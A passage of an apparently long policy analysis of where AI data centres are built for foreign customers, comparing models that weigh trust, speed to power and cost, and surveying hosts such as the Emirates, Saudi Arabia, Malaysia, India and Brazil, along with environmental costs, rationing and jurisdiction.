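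The individual figures are rough, and their general order is more believable than any single number. The first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six $190 million and the six after that $334 million, which is odd because each delay is the same length.

Time to power is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The ranking of countries by site value largely follows these times, with the Emirates first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany last. Modest changes in timing reorder the rest. The default ranking leaves out the effect of the war between the United States and Iran, and two scenarios that include it also reorder the rest.

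| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Default | Emirates 1st, United States 2nd, India 5th |
| United States nine months faster | United States 1st |
| United States one year slower | United States 5th, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India |
| India one year faster | India 2nd |
| Emirates 18 months slower | Emirates 4th |
| Short war: six-month delay, dearer insurance and construction | Emirates 1.7% below the United States |
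| Long war: one-year delay, still dearer insurance and construction | Emirates 6th, 7.8% below the United States |

These times come from completed and announced projects, and announced projects often run late. They also assume a favourable location within each country, such as Texas rather than Massachusetts, and leave out the planning that precedes approval. For each country, Phillips-Robins and colleagues average the time for a site that waits for the grid and the time for one that starts on its own gas turbines. A company that has to wait for the grid in a crowded region could take much longer than the national figure.

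The grid is the biggest cause of delay. In North America, large transformers take more than two years to arrive on average, and sometimes five. In India, new lines between states typically take 30 to 36 months, before any disputes over land. Rules also matter. The Texas grid connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the United States, because it lets generators connect before the network upgrades are complete and reduces their output when lines would overload. Some of the queue consists of speculative requests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that two-thirds of data centres' requests for power are withdrawn when the developers have to pay.

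Energy will partly decide which countries can compete, but how soon power is available may matter more than its price. The Jakarta Post cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid bottlenecks and connection queues will put about 20% of the world's planned data-centre capacity at risk by 2030. A country with expensive power available next month may therefore be more attractive than one with cheap power available in three years.

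### Why the two models disagree

Hardware is the main cost in both models, and their results suggest that subsidised electricity is a poor way to attract data centres. The models differ on which factor matters most, largely because each leaves out the factor that is decisive in the other.

Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) lists the data behind the trade model. The data include construction costs, electricity prices, temperatures, network delays and governance scores, but nothing on how long permits or grid connections take. Slow grid connections could affect the results only indirectly, by limiting a country's capacity, so the model could not have been used to show that the speed of permits or connections was decisive.

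The financial model was just as unlikely to show that trust was decisive, because it concentrates on supply and eight of its ten countries are rich democracies. The other two are India and the Emirates, so the model probably includes none of Lokshin's low-cost exporters with poor access to OECD customers. It also assumes that the owner pays with its own cash, which leaves out local operators who have to borrow at 18%.

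Speed is the most important factor on the list from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but a fairly small amount of distrust could outweigh it. In their model, a 5% rise in revenue increases the value of a site by about 8.5%. If a fall in revenue has the same effect in reverse, a site that had to cut its prices by just over 3% to win over wary customers would lose as much value as it would from a year's delay. With a sovereignty premium of 10%, it would have to cut them by about 9% to match a trusted rival, and would lose roughly 15% of its value, compared with about 9% for a delay of 18 months.

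Whether customers can demand such discounts depends on how scarce compute is. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a rent of $10 an hour for each GB200, with the chips in use 70% of the time. At that price, a 100-megawatt site earns about $24 million per megawatt a year. Tencent's reported price at Oracle is $1.60 an hour per chip, or about $6 million per megawatt a year if each chip needs 2.2 kilowatts. The comparison is inexact because Oracle's chips may be less powerful and Tencent signed a large five-year contract, which normally brings a discount. Still, the gap is wide enough to affect the conclusions.

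At $10 an hour, a difference of 12–20% in production costs hardly matters. The seller makes a large profit anywhere and wants to start as soon as possible, and customers who need chips urgently can't be too selective about location. One Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now". If rents are close to costs, the same difference can wipe out the profit, and a customer with several offers can turn down a host it distrusts. Electricity also takes a larger share of revenue. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it takes less than 5% of the American site's revenue in the financial model, but would take about 10% at Tencent's price. The financial model is therefore more useful for understanding a shortage, and the trade model for understanding a market in which supply has caught up.

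### How good is the estimate of distrust?

Lokshin's main conclusion depends on the size of the sovereignty premium, and the evidence for that is thin. None of the datasets Lokshin lists records how far one country trusts another or what buyers have paid for compute in different countries, so the premiums did not come from comparing actual sales. The closest measures are the World Bank's scores for the rule of law and the quality of regulation, but a country's score is the same for every buyer, whereas the premium is supposed to differ between buyers.

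This weakens the result but does not refute it. If production costs differ by 12–20% at most, a premium of about that size will stop nearly all exports from distrusted countries, whether the figure was carefully measured or guessed. The model shows convincingly that a modest premium would be enough, but it does not show that buyers apply one.

The model may also count governance twice. Lokshin's index of grid reliability combines a governance score with the author's own rating of each grid and an adjustment for sanctions, so a country with weak courts gets a lower reliability score even if its electricity never fails. The same weakness counts against the country again if the sovereignty premium also reflects governance.

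A better estimate would be hard to make, partly because buyers want different things. One may care only about keeping its data out of foreign hands, while another worries that a foreign government will switch off its service. AII's *Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026) argues that buyers have no good way to tell which kinds of sovereignty they need and which they are paying for. If so, two offers of "sovereign" compute can differ in price because they are different products, and the price difference is weak evidence of trust in the countries involved.

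Trust, financing and speed are also hard to separate. Lokshin writes that a credible country needs, among other things, stable regulation, access to finance and power contracts that investors can rely on. A country that offered all of these would probably build faster too. *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), another World Bank paper, treats classical cost advantages and the quality of institutions as working together. Veldia's cheap electricity, for example, gives it a price advantage only once its operators can borrow at reasonable rates.

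### What would decide between trust and speed

Investment figures suggest that customers matter, but they do not separate the effect of trust from other factors. The United States received 51% of the world's investment in hyperscale data centres (the very large sites that the big cloud companies favour) in 2024, and China and Europe received 16% each, according to the Atlantic Council's *Powering data centers in emerging markets* (2026). Europe matched China despite its crowded power grids. But Europe has hundreds of millions of well-off customers, many of whom want their data kept nearby, which means that much of the investment there is unrelated to exports.

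India poses the same difficulty. The American company Colt needed six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt data centre, whereas the first 147 megawatts of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had power after 13 months. The two periods may not start at the same stage, but India is clearly slow. It still attracts more investment than most developing countries, which its enormous home market could explain even if trust played no part. Kyrgyzstan has only 5 megawatts, and distrust, expensive capital and a weak grid would each be enough to explain that.

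The most useful evidence would be rental prices for the same chip, on the same terms, in several countries. If customers consistently paid less in some of them, and the discount was larger for buyers from countries with poor relations with the host, that discount would be the sovereignty premium. Operators have these prices in their contracts but rarely publish them. Records of which sites developers rejected, and why, would also help, because price data doesn't include buyers who refuse to use a country at any price.

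Policy changes could provide another test. Britain and France have tried to speed up data centre development, France by preparing sites where land permits are already in place. If investment in such countries jumps while their laws and alliances stay the same, that will support Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Lokshin's account would gain support if a low-cost country signed a data-protection agreement with the European Union and attracted European customers without connecting data centres any faster. A loan guarantee from a development bank would help isolate the third factor, since it makes capital cheaper without easing customers' worries about their data.

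The war in the Gulf is a poor test of whether distrust matters mainly when customers have a choice, because it brought delay and political risk at the same time. A fall in rental prices would be a better test. If the hypothesis is right, distrusted hosts, even those that built quickly, should be the first to lose business as compute becomes plentiful.

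## The regions building compute for foreign customers

Several governments are already building data centres for foreign customers, without knowing whether those customers will care more about trust or speed. They hope some of the demand will come from the United States, where large data centres have become unpopular. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. In another poll, opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months.

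Most of these countries have announced far more capacity than they have built, and the number of megawatts running is usually the hardest figure to find.

### The Emirates

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest such project outside the United States, that would begin with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42's subsidiary Khazna is building that data centre, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

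The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are late. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) quotes an official who promised them for that quarter. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, Khazna announced only in early December 2026 that it had finished the two buildings, which are now entering commissioning, the testing stage before regular use. They have enough power for about 90,000 chips at 2.2 kilowatts each. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 megawatts for 2026, two and a half times what Khazna has built at the campus, and says that a first batch of Nvidia chips had arrived by May.

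OpenAI and Oracle count as foreign customers because they will run machines that G42 houses, but it is unknown how much of their work will be for users outside the Emirates. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants AI services to become an export business and has said that the infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* points out that this figure describes network connections and that G42 has published no forecast of export revenue. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that Google, Microsoft and several chip companies were in advanced talks about joining the campus.

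The Emirates can offer these companies state capital, quick permits and a mix of gas, nuclear and solar power. Their time to power of about 22 months was the shortest that Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported. Supplying the whole campus will be harder, because at full capacity it could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The war with Iran has also made a single huge site look unwise, and the government is reportedly planning several smaller ones instead (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*).

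### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's main compute exporter is meant to be Humain, which is owned by the state's Public Investment Fund and the oil company Aramco. Marks's *The Landlord Question* gives Humain's 2030 target as 1.9 gigawatts, but Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) gives it as 3 gigawatts.

Humain planned to open data centres of up to 100 megawatts each in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). It is unclear whether they opened on time. The biggest Gulf projects of 2025 were all still under construction in spring 2026, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*.

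Humain's other projects are at earlier stages. Humain and the developer DataVolt have started work on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Humain was still seeking a builder in October for a 100-megawatt data centre at Al-Saad, east of Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). It also plans a 6-gigawatt campus at Al-Saad. MEED Projects' *Humain* listed that campus at zero progress in May, but Humain had picked an infrastructure contractor by late September, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

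In November, Humain signed two loans that together cover far more power capacity than the chips they finance would use. One, for up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt of computing. The other, for up to $293 million, pays for chips that would use about 25 megawatts. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, the second loan provides about $26,000 per chip, a little over half of what Nscale borrowed per chip in Norway. Humain will therefore probably need other money even for those 25 megawatts. Aramco is putting in about $2.6 billion in cash this year.

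Humain has found foreign customers. The American video start-up Luma AI has contracted for all of a planned 100-megawatt site, according to a November 2025 news story carried by LexisNexis. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, where operations should begin in phases from the end of 2027. An unnamed American customer is to get another 50 megawatts, though that deal is not final either. The three deals would total up to 200 megawatts, about a tenth of the lower target for 2030.

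Humain's plan is one of the few that separate foreign from domestic use. The company wants to add up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia chips, or about 27,000 GPUs. Of the 70 megawatts in the second phase, 50 are for the unnamed American customer and 20 are for Humain's own cloud service, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*. Even this split is incomplete, because Humain's cloud may also have foreign customers. Amazon is to provide another 50 megawatts for Humain by 2028, according to Rijo (2026), *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028*.

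Cheap electricity is the usual argument for building data centres in Saudi Arabia. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* calls the Gulf states increasingly indispensable to the expansion of AI. Marks cites KAPSARC, a Saudi research centre, which puts the Saudi tariff for cloud computing at 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 9 cents for American industry, and estimates that building in Saudi Arabia lowers a data centre's lifetime cost by 30%. If that cost includes the chips, electricity alone cannot explain the saving. Running a 1.4-kilowatt chip would cost about 6 cents an hour less at the Saudi tariff, which is less than 5% of the $1.26 that a GPU-hour costs in the invented country of Caldria. The rest would have to come from cheap state finance, land or tax breaks.

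Marks doubts that there will be enough customers. American AI developers have committed most of their training compute through 2027 to suppliers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Businesses that want to run finished models care about price and delay, and can also choose Virginia, Dublin or Singapore. Chinese developers are short of compute and would be natural customers, but they are also the ones most likely to make Saudi Arabia lose its access to American chips.

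### Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia

Malaysia's data centres first served Singapore, which has customers and undersea cables but little land or power, so operators built across the strait in Johor state, partly on former palm oil plantations. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all invested in Malaysia. Johor is close enough to Singapore for work that needs fast responses, so it attracts customers that data centres in the Gulf cannot easily win.

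Malaysia had about 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2023. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* cites an early 2025 projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis of about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, nearly half of it suitable for the most advanced AI chips. The projection probably overstates how much will be in use. By mid-2025, Malaysia's main electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, had agreed to supply around 6 gigawatts to data centres, but those already connected were drawing well under 1 gigawatt.

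The customers are unusually easy to identify. SemiAnalysis expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts by 2027, or 18% of the projected total. DayOne, a data centre company formerly part of China's GDS, was adding 415 megawatts, much of it for ByteDance. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion.

This reliance on Chinese tenants is also Malaysia's main weakness. According to Compute Forecast's *Singapore's AI Data Center Standard*, American rules now require a licence for some data centres, in any country, that give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. A data centre in Johor that has power and cooling could therefore still stand empty.

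Singapore has over 1.4 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, and its government decides how much more anyone may build. Singaporean companies also buy compute abroad for others. Spring, for example, bought it from Nscale in Norway.

Indonesia is taking some of the demand that Singapore turns away, mostly on the island of Batam, a short ferry ride from the city. The Chinese company Range IDC has committed $5 billion to a data centre there, its first outside mainland China, and Firmus plans its 360-megawatt campus on the same island. Tencent's planned lease in Indonesia is far smaller.

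### India

India has a huge market at home, which makes its exports hard to measure. The government's IndiaAI Mission has deployed 34,381 GPUs through 14 cloud providers, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026). These GPUs are for Indian researchers, start-ups and public bodies. If all of them were H100s, they would draw about 44 megawatts, not counting cooling. The large commercial projects are for foreign companies. In October 2025, for example, Google announced a gigawatt-scale site in Visakhapatnam, at a cost of $15 billion over five years. Google can use such a site to serve both Indian and foreign customers.

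To encourage compute exports, India's budget of February 2026 offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on cloud services they sell to customers abroad from Indian data centres. Before that, a company with machines in India had reason to fear that the tax authorities would treat the machines as a taxable branch and tax part of its profit from customers elsewhere. The companies must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays tax as usual.

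India still taxes the local company that runs the data centre. If that company belongs to the same group as its foreign customer, the two could set an artificially low price and leave little profit in India. The budget therefore lets the local company declare a profit of 15% of its costs, which the tax authorities will accept. A company with costs of $100 million would declare a profit of $15 million and, at a tax rate of about 25%, pay a little under $4 million. India exempts the profit on the cloud service itself from tax for two decades.

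The reseller rule should also produce a paper record of which sales are domestic. Most hosts have no such record, and nobody has yet published totals from this one.

### The Nordic countries and Canada

Northern Europe has cool air, stable law and clean electricity, and in Lokshin's terms its sovereignty premium is low for Western buyers. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to rent capacity at Narvik in northern Norway for about $6.2 billion over five years. The region also attracts Chinese buyers, although the chips ByteDance rents in Norway through Spring use only about 5 megawatts.

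The cold climate saves little money in the financial model from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Clean power is a clearer advantage for customers with climate targets. But governments have become less generous with it. Sweden ended its electricity tax discount for data centres in 2023, partly because factories and households wanted the same power.

Canada has similar attractions and sits next to the largest group of customers. It also has many more data centres applying for power than its grid can connect. In mid-2025 Alberta's grid operator had requests for over 16 gigawatts from data centres and allowed 1.2 gigawatts to connect by 2028. The federal government has set aside about C$2 billion for compute for Canadian researchers and companies. Most of the private projects have no published split between Canadian and foreign customers.

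### The newcomers

Kazakhstan has more definite plans than most newcomers. *Power, Pathways, and Policy* (Meirkhanova, 2026) reports that the Singaporean company GK Hyperscale wants to spend $1.5 billion on 200 megawatts of capacity there, and that customers have reserved over 60% of Akashi, a 100-megawatt data centre. Akashi needs more reliable power than the grid can guarantee, so its operator is considering its own power station of up to 1 gigawatt.

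The network is as big a problem. About 95% of Kazakhstan's web traffic passes through Russia, and the country has about 17 fibre-optic lines to Russia but only two to China. In the formula for export capacity, N would be low for any customer who refused to send data through Russia, however many chips Kazakhstan installed. A cable under the Caspian Sea, due by the end of 2026, should help. No large cloud company had opened a cloud region in Central Asia by April.

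Armenia is relying on one company, the start-up Firebird, which in 2025 announced a $500 million AI data centre with Nvidia chips and about 100 megawatts of power. A country of 3 million people could hardly use all of that capacity. The project depends on American export licences, as does nearly every newcomer that wants Nvidia's best hardware.

Argentina's best-known project, a data centre of up to 500 megawatts, is still only a letter of intent, which OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy, signed in October 2025. An investment law that promises large projects stable taxes for 30 years is meant to reassure foreign investors who remember the country's defaults.

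Brazil has the clearest case of a data centre meant for export. The site, at Pecém on the north-eastern coast, is due to serve TikTok, with about 200 megawatts of capacity in its first phase. It is in an export processing zone, where companies get tax relief because they sell mainly abroad. Brazil's grid is mostly renewable, and Pecém is near the undersea cables that land at Fortaleza.

In 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a data centre at Kenya's Olkaria geothermal field, which would start at 100 megawatts and which they hope to expand to 1 gigawatt. Syed and colleagues note that the Stargate UAE campus alone would use roughly as much power as all of Kenya's power stations can produce, so a gigawatt would be a very large share of Kenya's supply. Chinese money is funding a 5,000-acre technology city outside Nairobi.

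| Host | Running or built | Being built or planned | Foreign customers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates | 200 MW built at the campus, in testing | 5 GW in all | OpenAI, Oracle | War, power for the full campus |
| Saudi Arabia | No public total | 100 MW under way at Oxagon; 1.9 to 3 GW by 2030 | Luma AI, Nebius, an unnamed American customer | Too few signed customers |
| Malaysia | Well under 1 GW in use in mid-2025 | 3.5 GW by 2027, on an early-2025 projection | ByteDance, Oracle, firms in Singapore | American licences, power, water |
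| Singapore | Over 1.4 GW, all uses | At least 200 MW on offer in 2025 | No public list | Land and power |
| Indonesia | No public total | 360 MW in one Batam project | Tencent | American licences |
| India | About 44 MW of public AI chips | 1 GW or more at Visakhapatnam | No public list | Slow construction, water |
| Norway | 5 MW known for ByteDance | Microsoft's capacity at Narvik | ByteDance, Microsoft | Competition for power |
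| Canada | No public total | 1.2 GW allowed in Alberta by 2028 | No public list | Grid connections |
| Kazakhstan | No AI total | 300 MW in two projects | No public list | Grid, traffic through Russia |
| Brazil | No AI total | 200 MW at Pecém | TikTok | Unsettled tax rules |

None of these countries publishes the share of its AI compute that serves foreigners. Contracts are partial evidence for Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Brazil, but a customer's nationality doesn't show where its users are. ByteDance could use Malaysian chips to serve TikTok users in Malaysia, and an Emirati ministry could buy an OpenAI service that runs in Abu Dhabi. To separate domestic from foreign use, operators would have to report where their customers' users are, and most have no reason to do so.

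### What hosting costs

Electricity is the largest local burden. In KAPSARC's high-growth scenario, AI data centres use up to 11.6% of Saudi Arabia's electricity by 2030. Marks points out that the state can easily cover the gap between its tariff and the cost of generation when data centres use 1% of the supply, but at 11% it may have to pass the cost on to households or other industries. If data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts all year, the state would need to spend about $166 million on subsidies for each cent per kilowatt-hour that the tariff fell below cost.

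Syed and colleagues modelled the water use and carbon emissions of a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 H100s in several countries. They multiplied its energy use by the water needed for cooling per kilowatt-hour in each climate, and separately by the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour on each national grid. The figures below assume evaporative cooling and a building that uses 1.8 watts in total for each watt of computing.

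| Country | Water per year | CO₂ per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emirates | 34.3 million litres | 9,624 tonnes |
| India | 22.9 million litres | 13,795 tonnes |
| Kenya | 13.7 million litres | 1,964 tonnes |
| Sweden | no figure | 412 tonnes |

At the Emirati rate, 1 gigawatt of computing would evaporate about 26 billion litres of water a year in one of the world's driest countries. Much of the Emirates' drinking water comes from desalination, which takes energy. The estimate is an upper bound, based on national averages and the highest plausible water use for the Emirates. Syed and colleagues calculated that immersion cooling, in which the chips sit in a bath of fluid, would reduce that water use by 98.3%. The carbon figures depend less on the design of the building. Sweden's advantage over the Emirates comes entirely from its grid, because in the model the same machines use the same amount of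 electricity in both countries.

Some of the land is desert, and some is inhabited. Humain's 6-gigawatt campus would cover 24 square kilometres of desert. At Pecém, the indigenous Anacé people object that the authorities did not consult them properly and that the data centre threatens their land and water. Trinidad and Tobago signed data centre agreements with American companies in July, and critics there asked whether an island nation of 1.5 million people could supply the power and water.

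The host regions get few permanent jobs in return. Over 5,000 people were building the first phase of Stargate UAE in December 2025, but a finished data centre needs technicians and guards rather than builders. A $300 million American investment in Africa Data Centres produced 31.3 megawatts of capacity and roughly 100 direct jobs, according to Syed and colleagues. That is about three jobs per megawatt, or $3 million for each job. The announcement in Trinidad promised over 5,000 jobs. At the Africa Data Centres ratio, that many jobs would require more than 1,500 megawatts of capacity, so most of them are presumably in construction or at other companies.

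Syed and colleagues conclude that no country can at the same time maximise its control over AI, protect its environment and keep resources affordable for its citizens. As stated, this is nearly true by definition, since anything that uses power and water competes with other uses. Their more practical finding is that the choice of site and cooling matters a lot. Still, a country that builds compute for export puts the same strain on its resources and environment as one that builds for itself, while foreign customers get the services.

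### What the advocates answer

Supporters of the Gulf projects think critics focus too narrowly on the data centre, and that payment for hosting is only the first benefit. The Middle East Institute has published an argument that the Gulf states could become a third world centre of compute, after the United States and China, by building quickly at home and then linking their networks. Marks adds that a host can develop local construction, power and cooling companies and later move into AI itself, as Singapore did in semiconductors over 30 years of investment in universities and engineers. Ireland, however, has hosted American cloud companies for decades without making a similar move.

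This argument depends partly on tenants staying. Marks writes that moving is expensive for them because their data, models and customers are tied to the site, which gives the host more power over a tenant than an oil exporter has over a buyer. But Marks also describes inference as migratory and sensitive to price, and Gulf data centres seem most likely to attract inference work. The host's power would be greatest over tenants running large training projects, and the Gulf has announced few of those so far.

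The answer on power is better supported. A data centre can pay for electricity infrastructure that others later use. Others might use the substations financed by Humain's loan if computing demand falls short, or electricity from Akashi's power station if it produces more than the site needs. Whether the public benefits depends on who may connect and at what price. A new plant that serves only a data centre does not supply electricity to the 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who lack it.

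Countries with clean grids and spare power can also make an environmental case for exporting compute. Moving work from the Emirates to Sweden would cut emissions by about 96%, based on figures from Syed and colleagues. Costa Rica, which generates 98% of its electricity from renewable sources, already uses this as a selling point. The case is weaker if the data centre takes clean power from local users, who then burn gas or coal.

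### How hosts ration data centres

Singapore has the longest experience of restricting new data centres. It stopped approving them in 2019, resumed in 2022 and has since awarded capacity by competition. The two government agencies in charge, the Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, awarded about 80 megawatts to four winners in 2023. Their second call for applications, in December 2025, offered at least 200 megawatts. Applicants had to get at least half of their power from approved green sources and achieve a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 or lower. PUE is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computers, so 1.25 allows one watt of overhead for every four watts of computing.

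These limits are separate from the American licences for Chinese customers. An operator in Singapore may need permission from the Singaporean government to build and from the US government to serve some of its tenants.

Johor has also become more selective. A state committee set up in 2024 rejected nearly 30% of applications in its first months, and the state later stopped approving the less advanced types of data centre because they used too much water. Singapore's rationing had pushed demand across the strait to Johor, and Johor's restrictions may now push some of that demand to Batam.

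Canadian provinces ration grid connections. Every two years, British Columbia holds a competition for 300 megawatts for AI data centres and 100 megawatts for other data centres. Alberta limits connections to 1.2 gigawatts and, from the end of 2026, charges large data centres that use the grid a yearly levy of 2% of the value of their computer hardware. On a $35,000 chip, the levy is $700 a year, or 8 cents an hour, which is more than half of what Caldria's operators pay for a chip's electricity. Companies can deduct the levy from their provincial income tax, so it falls mainly on those that report little profit in Alberta.

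Saudi Arabia screens projects through its lending. Its National Infrastructure Fund, which made the two loans to Humain, wants at least half of a project's capacity to be under contract or in advanced negotiation before it lends, and sets a PUE target of 1.4, according to Nexithon Technologies. The capacity condition makes the state less likely to pay for empty buildings, provided that negotiations counted as "advanced" usually lead to contracts.

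Brazil tried to reserve some compute for its own people. In September 2025 the government introduced Redata, a tax scheme that suspended federal taxes on data centre equipment, and in return asked operators to offer at least 10% of their capacity to the domestic market. It did so by provisional measure, which lapses within months unless Congress turns it into law and is therefore a poor basis for a data centre meant to last 15 years. In the formula for export capacity, such a reserve lowers L, the number of chips that foreigners may use, to 90% of the total. The reserve would not reduce exports if Brazilians already wanted that much capacity.

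Some governments restrict the data instead. Meirkhanova warns that broad requirements to keep data inside the country can deter large cloud companies if a government imposes them before the country has reliable power and network links. She recommends building the market first and adding controls as risks appear. But a government that has already attracted a few very large tenants may find it difficult to impose new conditions on them.

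## Who controls a data centre on foreign soil

A host government has most power over a data centre before anyone builds it, when it can still refuse a permit or a grid connection. Once the machines are running, it has to share control. At Nscale's planned site in Indonesia, where Tencent wants to lease 6,000 Nvidia chips, four parties would have a hold on the same machines:

- Indonesia, as the host, can send police or inspectors into the building.
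- Britain, as the operator's home state, can give legal orders to Nscale.
- The United States, as the supplier state, can set conditions on the use of Nvidia's chips and refuse to supply more of them.
- Tencent, as the customer, has a contract. It can sue, stop paying or take its work elsewhere, and it may hold the only keys to its data.

China also has some indirect control, because it can give orders to Tencent. When an American company runs a data centre in Texas for American customers, all of these powers fall under one country, whose courts can settle any conflict between them. When a country sells compute to foreigners, no single court has the authority to settle all such conflicts.

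### Legal claims and actual control

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make and enforce rules. The host state can claim jurisdiction over a data centre under the territorial principle of international law, which covers what happens inside a state's borders and sometimes acts abroad that have large effects at home. The operator's home state can claim it under the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The American CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, obliges providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control even if the servers are abroad. China has comparable laws for its own companies. Local subsidiaries complicate the home state's claim. Amazon's German subsidiary is a German company, so the US government would normally send its order to the American parent.

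The supplier state's claim fits neither principle well. American export law still applies to many chips after they leave the United States, and to some that foreign companies make with American technology. Foreign companies mostly comply, whatever they think of the claim, because they can lose access to the next generation of chips if they break the rules.

A legal claim gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this depends on the government's means of enforcement, whether the company cooperates and what other states have agreed to. In 2013 a US court issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016. The US government still had not been able to get the emails more than four years after the warrant, when the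 case was before the Supreme Court and Congress settled the matter by passing the CLOUD Act in 2018.

Other orders take effect almost at once. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July. The order covered models, not data centres, but a cloud company could probably cut off a foreign site just as fast.

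### Who operates data centres outside the United States

American companies run data centres all over the world, so the nationality principle gives the United States a claim over many sites abroad. Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how many. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about sovereign computing projects for each of 193 countries, and searched by hand where the answer was unclear. They then read the underlying press reports and official announcements, recorded 26 facts about each project and checked everything a script had extracted. By the time they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion, though some were still only plans.

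A company counted as an operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it. Well-known cloud companies counted as operators by default, unless they turned out to have supplied only money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | about 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
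| From another country | 12% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies have a much larger share of the investment than of the projects because they tend to run the biggest sites. Their exact share is uncertain because more than half of the projects, with 36% of the investment, have no identified operator. The American share of investment could be anywhere from 48%, if none of those operators are American, to 84%, if all of them are. It would be 75% if the unidentified operators resembled the identified ones. The search may also have favoured big American companies, because the Perplexity query mentioned partnerships with large companies and small local operators are less likely to make the news.

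Richardson and colleagues put the share of investment under foreign operators at about 53%, but this figure counts Chinese companies' data centres in China as foreign-operated. Chinese operators outside China account for only 1%, so the foreign share should be about 49% and the domestic share about 15%.

They also estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over 76% of the world's compute. They take an industry figure of 54% for the capacity on American soil and add 48% of the rest. With Epoch AI's more recent figures for AI compute, the result is higher. If American companies operate none of China's 10% and 48% of the 18% in all other countries, the total is

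72% + 0.48 × 18% ≈ 81%

Both results use investment as a measure of compute, although a dollar buys different amounts of building and labour in different countries. The 775 projects also predate Stargate UAE and Humain. If state-backed companies in the Gulf operate much of what they build, the American share abroad will fall.

### Does building at home bring sovereignty?

Compute sovereignty is a state's ability to decide how the compute it relies on is used, and to keep using it against another state's will. Many governments justify domestic data centres as a way to get it. Their argument needs four premises:

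1. A data centre on a country's territory is subject to that country's law.
2. A state whose law applies to a data centre can decide what the data centre does.
3. No other state can stop the data centre from working.
4. The compute that the country relies on is in that data centre.

If all four are true, a country that builds data centres at home gains compute sovereignty.

The first premise is nearly always true. A government can sign away part of its authority, but it has to choose to do so.

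A host government can stop a data centre more easily than it can direct it. Any government can have the electricity cut off. To use the machines for its own purposes, it needs passwords, software and engineers, and it usually has to get these from the operator. It can threaten the operator with fines or the loss of its licence, and these threats work best on companies with a lot of other business in the country. A state that owns the operator is in a much stronger position.

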